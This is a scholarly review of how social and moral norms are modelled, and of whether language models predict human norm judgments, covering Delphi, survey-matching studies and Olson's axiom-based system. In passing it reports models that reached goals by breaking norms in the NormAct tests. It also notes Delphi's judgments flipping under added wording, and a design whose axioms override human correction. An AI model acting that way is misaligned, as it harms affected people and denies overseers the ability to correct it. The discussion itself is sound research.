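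They also suggest that people usually follow the implicit norm when it conflicts with an explicit one, and that argument cannot dislodge implicit norms. Someone can talk herself out of a duty to give to a distant charity by noting that richer people give nothing, but she can't talk herself into feeling comfortable with a stranger's face ten centimetres from hers. A counterexample is a British driver in France, who nearly always follows the explicit rule to keep right despite decades of driving on the left, though she may slip when she is tired.

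Leibo and colleagues define a norm by its sanctions, as Axelrod and Coleman do. A behaviour is normative if a conventional pattern of sanctioning, shared by people who are mostly strangers, encourages it or discourages the alternative. Sanctions, which here include approval, work mainly by informing people rather than by harming the offender. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister will never hear of it, but your friend learns what people expect of prime ministers.

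### How the theory handles context, culture and change

Context needs no special treatment in this model, because everything Alice notices goes into the workspace and can affect what *p* predicts. A modeller therefore does not have to list the conditions under which a norm holds or its endless exceptions. Alice still has to notice the facts that matter, though, because a "Silence" sign she overlooks never reaches the workspace.

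Culture enters through what *p* has learned. Leibo and colleagues assume that adults who share a language and culture have nearly the same *p* for customary situations and differ mainly in their memories. They add that a language model trained only on text from 1950 would learn different norms about men and women, or about authority, than one trained on text from 2025. Eriksson and colleagues have begun to test whether current models can estimate such changes. They asked the models to estimate everyday norms both now and twenty years ago and, in an exploratory analysis, compared the difference with the change between the two international surveys.

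Norms can change rapidly in this account because people follow precedent. Alice remembers many examples of how people behave, so one person behaving differently hardly changes what *p* predicts. If many people change at once, she soon has many new examples and acts on them, which gives others another example to follow. Threshold models have the same feedback, but this account has no thresholds, so it provides no way to determine how many people must change.

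Fast change is harder to explain when the old norm is a habit, since the weights change slowly. Wearing a mask could spread quickly during the pandemic because it began as an explicit rule. The theory implies that if people had agreed just as quickly to stop shaking hands, many would still have held out a hand for some time. Testing this prediction would help to distinguish the theory from its rivals. Two of its other claims, that groups tend to keep their norms and that newcomers adopt them, are so far conjectures. In the debate experiments with invented norms, newcomers that were themselves language models often failed to learn the norms the group enforced.

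### One mechanism, or a great many hidden assumptions

Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is simpler than rational choice theories, which must assume that people maximise something and specify what each outcome is worth to them in every situation. Pattern completion needs only *p*. Leibo and colleagues do not deny that incentives affect behaviour, but hold that a goal such as "maximise profit" works as another sentence in the workspace.

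The theory looks simpler than it is if we count only its mechanisms. A payoff table for the common pot has a few numbers that anyone can inspect and dispute, whereas a language model has billions of weights, shaped by what people want and fear. The modeller also chooses the memories and questions, and could choose ones that lead Alice to eat the apple, eat the banana or go hungry. To test the theory, someone would have to fix the contents of the workspace before seeing what people do.

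The theory's proponents accept that it also explains little about how norms first arise, because it starts with people who already have a culture. Axelrod's games, by contrast, start without a norm. This limitation is not serious for a modeller who wants to know what an existing group considers appropriate, provided that *p* has learned the group's norms.

### Delphi

In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put Delphi online, an early attempt to learn moral judgments from examples. They trained a language model on about 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, largely from American crowd workers. Users could type in an act and get a short answer, such as "It's wrong" or "It's okay". Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save your child as acceptable, and killing one to please your child as wrong. Its answers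 matched human judgments about 92% of the time in the researchers' tests.

Users soon found that wording could change the model's judgments. For example, adding "if it makes everybody happy" to the description of a terrible act could turn disapproval into approval. A person who knew why the act was wrong would not have changed their mind because of that phrase.

Zeerak Talat and colleagues raised a different objection, which would hold even if Delphi never contradicted itself. Its training data recorded what particular people thought, and it presented an average of their opinions as a verdict. The answer "It's wrong" does not show who thinks so or how many disagree. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Delphi's creators describe it as a system that predicts the moral judgments of US participants. They acknowledge its biases and limited awareness of other cultures, and argue for combining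 learned judgments with explicit principles. This description answers part of the objection, but a user who sees only "It's wrong" may still take it for a ruling.

### Four models and 555 Americans

Later language models learned about norms without this kind of special training. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them. It paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as flirting at a job interview or playing cards in church. The human ratings came from the 2023 survey that repeated the 1974 study of American students. Each of the survey's 555 American participants had rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked each model five times to estimate the average American rating for each scenario, and averaged its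 answers. They then compared how far the model's estimates typically were from the average rating with how far each participant's ratings were.

| Model | Average error, in points | Participants with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

Unlike the participants, the models could answer in decimals. Rounding the models' answers made little difference, and the models still beat at least 96% of the participants.

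GPT-5 had a larger average error than GPT-4.5, although its estimates accounted for slightly more of the variation in the human ratings (91%, against 89%). This is possible because a model can put scenarios in nearly the right order and still rate many of them too high or too low.

Some of the errors were large. Americans rated reading in church 6.4 on average, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 about 2.4. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of reading hymns and scripture, while the models treated it as reading a novel. GPT-5 overestimated the rating at about 8. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema between 1 and 2, while people gave it 4, perhaps because mumbling is the considerate way to talk there. The models seem to have applied mumbling's generally bad reputation without accounting for the setting, which makes it more appropriate.

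### Why an average is hard for one person to match

The comparison favours the models. Suppose that five people rate whistling on a bus as 1, 3, 4, 6 and 6. The average is 4, and a model's estimate of 4.7 is closer to it than four of the five ratings. The third person's rating matches the average exactly, but nobody's own opinions will keep doing so over 50 scenarios. All five may know that people disagree about whistling and that the average is around 4, but the survey asked for their own ratings, so they had no occasion to use that knowledge.

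Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks differ, but argue that someone who rates how appropriate an act is reports her impression of a shared norm rather than a personal taste, so her rating is also an estimate. This is partly right, since people do rate some acts they would enjoy as inappropriate. But if a person thinks her neighbours are too strict about whistling, her rating will differ from her estimate of the shared norm.

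Haggstrom (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, considers the test rigged in favour of humans because the typical human answer defines the right one. But humans define it only collectively, so a person with unusual views counts as mistaken however well she understands everyone else.

A fairer test asks people, like the models, to estimate the average answer. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* reports such a test, with six models and 320 people on the same 555 scenarios. The models still clearly outperformed the average person, so their lead does not come only from people and models being given different tasks. Many people gave extreme answers, as if each act were simply right or wrong, even though they were asked what others would say on average.

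The same study found that averaging many people's estimates made them much more accurate, while averaging several models' estimates hardly helped. Combinations of people and models did best. People make different mistakes, which cancel out, but models tend to make the same ones. In the earlier study, the errors of the four models had an average correlation of about .49 with one another. If all the errors were of similar size, averaging the four models' estimates would reduce the typical error by about a fifth, whereas averaging estimates from four people with unrelated errors would halve it.

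A language model has learned from the writing of a great many people, so it is perhaps more like a crowd than a very perceptive individual. It also resembles one crowd much more than others. In the same kind of test across 90 societies, models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half.

A model that accurately predicts what is appropriate will not necessarily behave accordingly. Haggstrom makes this point in response to a blog post by three of the researchers. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI and compares the problem to the examinations of imperial China. Candidates for office had to write essays on Confucian ethics, and Yudkowsky's point is that this selected people who knew what the examiners wanted to hear. The *NormAct* tests also support Haggstrom's argument, since models often reached a goal by breaking a norm.

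### Advice about real dilemmas

People usually describe a situation and ask what to do, rather than asking for a number from 0 to 9. Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) built a test from such requests in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*. They transcribed 347 episodes of *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme in which a panel, usually of three guests, discusses listeners' problems, and extracted 3,023 dilemmas and the panel's advice. In one dilemma, a woman's partner, Finn, still sees his former girlfriend Pia and mentions it only when asked.

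One language model lists the actions that each answer recommends or discourages. A second decides which of the panel's actions match those of the model under test, which requires the same steps in the same order, the same people and the same conditions. Human annotators checked samples of both stages. The researchers then calculate two scores:

- Stated agreement is the number of matched actions on which both sides take the same view, divided by the total number of actions that the two sides list.
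- Explicit agreement is the same number divided by all matched actions, including those that one side recommends and the other discourages.

Suppose the panel advises the woman to explain her feelings to Finn and ask to meet Pia, and advises against leaving him. A model's advice is also to explain her feelings, but not to meet Pia, and to try couples therapy. The two agree on one action and disagree on another, so stated agreement is 1/6, or 17%, and explicit agreement is 1/2. Even if both had listed the same three actions with the same views, stated agreement would be only 3/6, so a low score on that measure is not as bad as it looks.

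Of the six models tested, Mistral Small 3.2, a fairly small model, agreed most with the panels, ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It may not know Danish norms best, because a model's measured agreement falls when it adds sensible suggestions that the panel did not think of. All the models did better on some topics than others, with higher agreement on quarrels between neighbours and on shared homes.

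Open-ended advice can include conditions that a rating leaves out. For example, Kostiuk and colleagues note that Danes generally avoid small talk on trains, unless the train is late. But the panel is a weaker standard than a survey, because a compromise among three people does not measure average Danish opinion. Its members are also often celebrities, the programme has reason to pick entertaining dilemmas, and guests may keep controversial opinions to themselves on air, as the researchers point out.

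Neither standard shows how divided a group is. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, found considerable disagreement within countries and concluded that comparing a model with the majority's choice measures only part of how well it matches people. A model could predict the majority's view every time without indicating that a third of the group objects.

### Reasons

A program that works from written rules can show which rule led to its verdict, but one that predicts a rating of 2.7 for reading in church has nothing comparable to show. If asked, it will give a reason, but that reason is another prediction, of what a person might say, and may have had no part in producing the rating.

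Leibo and colleagues think people are often in the same position. After surgeons cut the connection between the two halves of a patient's brain, the patient will confidently invent reasons for actions begun by the half that does not control speech. Expert bow makers among the Hadza of Tanzania did not know about some of the trade-offs in their own designs, and justified the designs with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". If people act first and find reasons later, a predictive model is at less of a disadvantage compared with them than it first appears.

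Even a reason given after a judgment is useful, because it commits the speaker to a view about other cases. If a librarian sends a man out because food damages the books, he can point out that his lunch is in a sealed box and hold her to her reason. Researchers can test a language model in a similar way. If it rates reading in church as inappropriate and gives disturbance as the reason, its rating should rise for someone who reads silently and fall for someone who reads a newspaper aloud. Checking this takes a new set of questions for every reason, which is more work than reading a written rule.

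### Conflicts between norms

A visitor to a library asks another reader the way to the exit. The norm of silence conflicts with the norm of helping strangers, and a rule-based program that holds both norms can detect the conflict. Leibo and colleagues explain the feeling of conflict as a state in which *p* assigns considerable probability to two incompatible continuations, here answering aloud and staying silent.

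But an even split can also mean that nobody minds either way, that the group is divided, or that *p* has learned too little about libraries. The proper response differs in each case. A reader who faces a real conflict might whisper, or lead the visitor outside before answering, because both norms still apply. To behave like this, a predictive model needs information about what would be wrong with each option, which the two probabilities do not contain.

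### The typical and the required

When Alice asks what someone like her would do, she learns what people typically do, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation. She may not learn what others think she should do, which is a normative expectation. Alice almost never eats plates, and if apples are forbidden, she almost never eats apples. The two probabilities could be identical, although only the one for apples reflects a norm.

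Ratings of appropriateness also don't show whether a behaviour is required or merely allowed. Americans gave reading in class an average of 7.9, which could mean either. A modeller could find out which by asking how appropriate it would be not to read. That rating should be low if the group requires reading and high if reading is optional.

Another remedy, suggested by Leibo and colleagues' own definition, is to predict how others would react. People would worry about Alice's teeth if she bit into the plate, but they would tell her off if she ate the forbidden apple. A language model can predict both reactions, so it may well contain the information needed to distinguish typical behavior from required behavior. Drawing out that distinction requires asking the model about the reaction as well as the act, and the tests of everyday norms asked only about the act.

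## Whether moral norms are a different target from social norms

Predicting how people would react to an act helps to separate what a group requires from what is typical, but it does not separate social norms from moral ones. At a funeral where everyone wears white, people would disapprove of a guest who wore red and of a guest who slapped the widow. If the family had announced that guests could wear any colour, wearing red would be fine, but most people would still condemn the slap even if the family had said it was allowed.

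A moral norm is one that people treat as binding whatever others do or expect. If moral norms are a separate kind and vary little between groups, a modeller could store a short list of them in advance and learn only the other norms from each group.

### Turiel's test

In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel began to test whether children distinguish moral rules from conventions. His teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, believed that young children see all rules alike, as orders that adults enforce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the method. An experimenter tells a child about a breach, asks whether it is wrong, and then asks whether it would still be wrong if the circumstances were different. Typical answers look like this:

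| Question | Pushing a child off a swing | Wearing pyjamas to school |
|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong? | Yes | Yes |
| Would it be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it? | Yes | No |
| Would it be wrong at a school in another country? | Yes | No |
| Why is it wrong? | It hurts the other child | It's against the school's rules |

Most children give these two patterns of answers by their fourth birthday. Turiel concluded that moral rules hold regardless of authority and place, and that they concern harm, justice or rights. Conventions help people coordinate, differ between places, and stop applying when the right authority cancels them. Later studies found the same two patterns across several nationalities and religions, and in children with autism.

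The second and third questions resemble Bicchieri's condition for a social norm, since they test whether a rule still applies when other people's expectations change. But they measure judgement, which can differ from behaviour.

### Wrongs without victims

One challenge to Turiel is that some people treat acts that hurt nobody as moral wrongs. In 1987 Richard Shweder and colleagues compared orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar with Christians and Jews in Chicago. Both groups condemned a man who kicked a sleeping dog. Only the Indian participants condemned a son who had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father's death, and their answers to Shweder's questions indicated that they saw this as a moral wrong.

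Turiel and colleagues replied that the Indian participants did see a victim, because they believed the son's meal would keep his father's soul from salvation. If so, the two groups share a rule against harming one's father but disagree about what harms him.

Jonathan Haidt and colleagues therefore asked people in the United States and Brazil directly whether anyone was hurt by acts such as eating the family dog after a car had killed it. People in Recife, a poorer Brazilian city, treated such acts as moral wrongs more often than people in Philadelphia did. Differences between social classes within each city were larger than those between cities. But unlike Turiel's questions, Haidt's covered punishment, which people also favour for breaches of convention, and left out authority. Two recent studies by Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues used questions closer to Turiel's, and participants' answers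 still fit the moral pattern for many acts they called harmless. The cross-cultural question is unsettled, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### Harm that an authority can excuse

Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) raised the opposite challenge, using harmful acts, in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*. They noted that researchers had tested only the kinds of harm that children do in playgrounds, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. They wrote scenarios in which adults cause harm and presented them to 1,635 people online. Each participant judged two versions of one scenario. In six of the nine pairs, rules or authorities forbade the act in only one version.

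| Act | Acceptable if not forbidden | Acceptable if forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing soldiers in interrogation training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

The other three pairs varied the place, the period or both, which also affected participants' judgments. Many thought it was acceptable for an officer on a cargo ship 300 years ago to whip a sailor who was drunk on duty, but not for an officer to do so in 2004. Slavery was acceptable to 11% of participants when it took place in ancient Greece and Rome, and to 7% when it took place in the American South.

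These figures show that harm does not always produce the moral pattern, but it may still usually do so. Even without a prohibition, 85% rejected the abuse of prisoners. Breaking an explicit order also adds disobedience to the harm, so a participant who thinks mild spanking is harmless enough could object only to the disobedience. Kelly and colleagues found that the order in which the two versions appeared affected the answers in most of their scenarios, and they were unsure how to interpret this.

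Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza (2009), in *The morality of harm*, repeated part of the study and asked participants for their reasons. Only 16% condemned the modern whipping while excusing the old one, compared with 41% in the original data, but for the soldiers' training the percentage was the same in both studies. Sousa and colleagues proposed a narrower rule, that people judge a harmful act wrong everywhere, whatever the authorities permit, if they also see it as unjust or as a violation of rights.

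In *On the Morality of Harm*, Stich, Fessler and Kelly answered that many rights are local. A 15-year-old who has passed the test has a right to a driving licence in New Zealand but not in India, and New Zealand's parliament could abolish that right. The proposal must therefore mean universal rights that no authority can remove. But anyone who thinks whipping violates such a right already accepts that whipping is wrong everywhere, so the proposal would show little more than that people reason consistently. *Harmful transgressions qua moral transgressions* later put the proposal in terms of "basic rights". That excludes driving licences, but a modeller still has to find out which rights a group considers basic.

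Sackris's *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* surveys work that has led many to deny that moral judgement is a distinctive kind of judgement. A modeller does not have to settle that dispute, but it is safer to record separately whether an authority can suspend a norm, how widely people apply it, and what reason they give for it than to label the norm "moral" or "conventional". In one study, Orthodox Jewish children said that some religious rules would hold whatever the authorities decided, but did not think they applied to everyone, so either label would misdescribe those rules.

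### Sixty societies

Moral norms might still be easier to model if they vary less than other norms. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse (2019) offered evidence for this in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*. They started from a theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation, and derived seven behaviours that people everywhere should value:

- helping family
- helping one's group
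- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources fairly
- respecting other people's property.

They then searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for passages about these behaviours, and coded whether the people described considered them good or bad. Of 962 judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where openly stealing from others could earn admiration as a show of dominance.

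The agreement is striking, but the method could detect only some of the possible differences. The researchers looked for seven behaviours they had chosen beforehand, so a society's rules about food or burial did not count, however seriously its members took them. They also did not find every behaviour in every society's records, and a behaviour might be missing because people did not value it or because no ethnographer recorded it.

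A more important objection is that agreement on broad values leaves open how people rank and apply them. Suppose an official has one job to fill and his cousin is the second-best candidate. Helping family favours the cousin, while fairness favours the best candidate. Two societies that value both could make opposite choices. Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and a society may not have a fixed ranking, since people might put family first when sharing food and fairness first when filling public jobs.

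Applying moral principles is as much trouble as ranking them. "Respect other people's property" does not specify what people can own, so in a slaveholding society, following it meant returning a runaway to his owner.

Moral norms therefore probably vary less at the level of general principles, such as the rule against unprovoked violence. This helps a modeller less than it seems to, because the hard cases involve violence committed for a reason. Kelly and colleagues found that their participants, most of whom lived in one country, disagreed about spanking and military training. The global survey of everyday norms similarly found that societies shared the same concerns but weighted them differently.

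### From what a group demands to what anyone ought to do

"Moral" can mean the opposite of "non-moral", which describes judgements about etiquette, for example, or the opposite of "immoral". Turiel's questions can help only with the first distinction. A slaveholder who sincerely believed that returning runaways was right everywhere, whatever the law said, would have shown the moral pattern in his answers even though his judgement was immoral.

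Suppose a program made no mistakes about any community. It reported which acts people there demand and how strongly, and which they would condemn even if every authority allowed them. There is an argument that this program would still not tell anyone what to do:

1. The program reports what a community demands.
2. Communities have demanded wrongs, such as the return of runaway slaves.
3. So the fact that a community demands an act does not settle whether anyone ought to do it.
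4. So the program's report does not settle what anyone ought to do.
5. So anyone who wants to act on the report needs a further standard, to decide which demands to meet.

The first premise is true because of how the program was described, and the later steps follow if the second premise is true. Relativists question the second premise because it is a moral judgement. We can reach the same conclusion without it by using David Hume's point that no statement about what is the case implies, by itself, what ought to be the case. This applies to communities with admirable norms too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, some philosophers use this gap between "is" and "ought" to deny that the science of moral judgement has any bearing on how we ought to live.

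That goes too far, because people often need facts about norms before they can apply a further standard. To follow the principle "Do not endanger people", a driver has to know which side of the road others use. In Britain, the principle and the local norm together give her a reason to keep left. A model of norms can supply the local norm, though not the principle.

A standard is also not better than a community's norms just because it is independent of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* describes Callicles, a character in Plato's *Gorgias*, who rejects conventional justice by appealing to nature. He thinks that, by nature, the strong should dominate the weak. A program that followed Callicles would have a standard independent of its community's norms, but it would behave worse than a program that followed those norms.

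### Three answers

A relativist rejects the second premise as stated, holding that an act is right or wrong only relative to some standard, usually a society's, and that no standard has authority over all the others. Returning a runaway was wrong by our standards and right by the slaveholders'. If that is correct, a model can at most describe a community's standards accurately, and it should always specify whose standards they are. Delphi's answer, "It's wrong", did not specify this.

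The relativist has to say which community's standards count. Enslaved people lived in the same towns as slaveholders and did not share the slaveholders' demands. The view also seems to imply that the first abolitionists were mistaken, since they opposed what most of their society accepted. A relativist can reply that a society's standards include general principles as well as particular rules, and that abolitionists appealed to the principle that all men are created equal. A model built on this reply would have to represent a community's principles and how its practices conflict with them, and ratings of single acts would not be enough for that.

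Moral realists accept the whole argument. They hold that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them, so everyone in a society could be mistaken about slavery, just as everyone could be mistaken about the cause of a disease. On this view, a model should keep separate records of what people demand and what is right, and treat the first as fallible evidence for the second. The second record is hard to fill in because realists often disagree with one another and have no agreed way to test a moral claim, as doctors can test a theory about a disease.

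Contractualists also accept that a community can be wrong, but they base the standard on people's reasons. For T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any set of principles that allowed it. Slavery is wrong on this view because the enslaved have overwhelming grounds for rejecting it, however many of their neighbours approve. A model of this standard needs to represent what each person stands to lose under a rule, including people whose objections the community ignores. Contractualist models that predict people's judgements have a different target, since people may imagine the wrong agreement or leave somebody out of it. Scanlon's standard is hard to model because deciding which objections are reasonable takes moral judgement, so a program could not get the answer from a list of complaints alone.

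### Why variation does not prove relativism

Moral disagreement between societies does not prove relativism, though people sometimes argue that it does. Societies can disagree about what is right even if one answer is correct for all of them, just as people have disagreed about the age of the earth.

Many moral differences are also compatible with moral realism because they come from different beliefs about the world or different circumstances. The participants in Bhubaneswar and Chicago may have disagreed about what happens to a dead man's soul, which is not a moral question. Washing a car every day may be harmless in a rainy country but selfish in a village with one well, and the same principle about fair shares explains both judgments.

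Variation can still be some evidence for relativism. If two societies agreed on all the facts and lived in similar circumstances but still disagreed about whom to help first, relativism would easily explain the disagreement, and a realist would have to show what one side had missed. Surveys rarely come close to testing this, because they record moral judgments without checking what else respondents believe.

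Agreement across societies does not establish moral realism either. If groups that valued cooperation tended to outlast those that did not, people everywhere would value it whether or not any moral fact made it good. A modeller who stores the seven behaviours found in 60 societies as universal values therefore has a well-supported description of what people value.

### A standard inside the program

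Olson tries to represent a community's norms and a standard for criticising them in one system. The work was partly motivated by Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was posting racist messages within a day. Olson argues that a program that learns only from people can be right about morality only by luck. A program that learns from its teachers that harming people is wrong would have learned the opposite with equal confidence if they had been joking or malicious.

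The system keeps three kinds of record:

- A *normative belief* is what some person or population thinks one should do, which the program learns from what they say.
- *Normative knowledge* is whatever the program can derive from a few built-in moral axioms together with facts about the world.
- A *normative attitude* is a norm that the program adopts for itself.

The program adopts a norm it can derive from the axioms, and adopts the population's belief only when it can derive nothing. Suppose everyone in the population says that driving drunk is fine. The program records this belief, but it also has the axiom that harming people is forbidden and the information that driving drunk harms people, so it derives that driving drunk is forbidden. If the same people say that one should slurp soup from the bowl, no axiom applies, and the program adopts the custom.

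Six of the seven axioms forbid harming people, lying, breaking agreements, acting unfairly, restricting people's freedom and keeping them from resources they need. The seventh requires helping people.

Olson tested the system with 109 examples from research in Turiel's tradition. In an "Inverted World", the program's teachers reversed every norm, requiring hitting people and eating with one's fingers.

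| In the Inverted World | Without axioms | With axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral cases judged correctly, of 34 | 0 | 28 |
| Reversed conventions learned, of 75 | 75 | 74 |

The only convention the program failed to learn concerned talking back to a teacher, which it linked to harm. All six of its moral errors concerned helping, because a general duty to help does not require every way of helping. The program therefore could not derive a duty to help an injured person, and it accepted its teachers' statements that one should not. It could derive a rule against hitting, since a ban on harm covers every way of harming.

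The axioms can also be too strict. Cutting someone with a scalpel harms them, so the program would rebuke a surgeon during a life-saving operation. Olson acknowledges this and, drawing on Scanlon, suggests that the system might instead give reasons for and against an act and leave the verdict to a person. The harm of the incision would then count against operating without settling the matter.

Olson makes a good argument for keeping the two kinds of record apart. Without that separation, a program cannot represent the thought that everyone around it is mistaken. But Olson largely assumes the moral standard itself. He takes moral realism for granted, remarking that ethics would otherwise have little to offer, and draws the seven axioms from research on moral development without defending each of them. Where earlier studies disagreed about whether an act was moral or conventional, Olson changed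 the labels to fit the axioms. The score of 28 out of 34 therefore measures how well the program enforces its axioms against bad teachers, not whether the axioms are right.

The argument about luck also applies to whoever writes the axioms. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, raises this objection, comparing the programmers to a God whose commands the program obeys because he gave them. The later reply is that the axioms are few and abstract, and that the people writing them should choose them as if they did not know their own place in society, an idea from John Rawls. This probably makes gross errors less likely. But the more abstract an axiom is, the more its application depends on the facts and definitions that connect it to particular acts. Olson added 120 facts and 20 rules by hand to make this connection, which requires deciding what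 counts as harm or unfairness.

People would also find it hard to correct a mistaken axiom, because the program ranks its axioms above anything they tell it. This is the same feature that protected it from the Inverted World. A designer could reduce the risk by letting people's objections trigger a review of an axiom without automatically overturning it.

The two-part design does not depend on realism, despite Olson's assumption. A relativist could replace the axioms with the community's own general principles, and the program could then flag a practice as inconsistent with them. A contractualist could replace them with a procedure for finding people who would have strong objections to a rule. Both would still need the record of what people demand, and would have to defend the principles or procedure they used alongside it.
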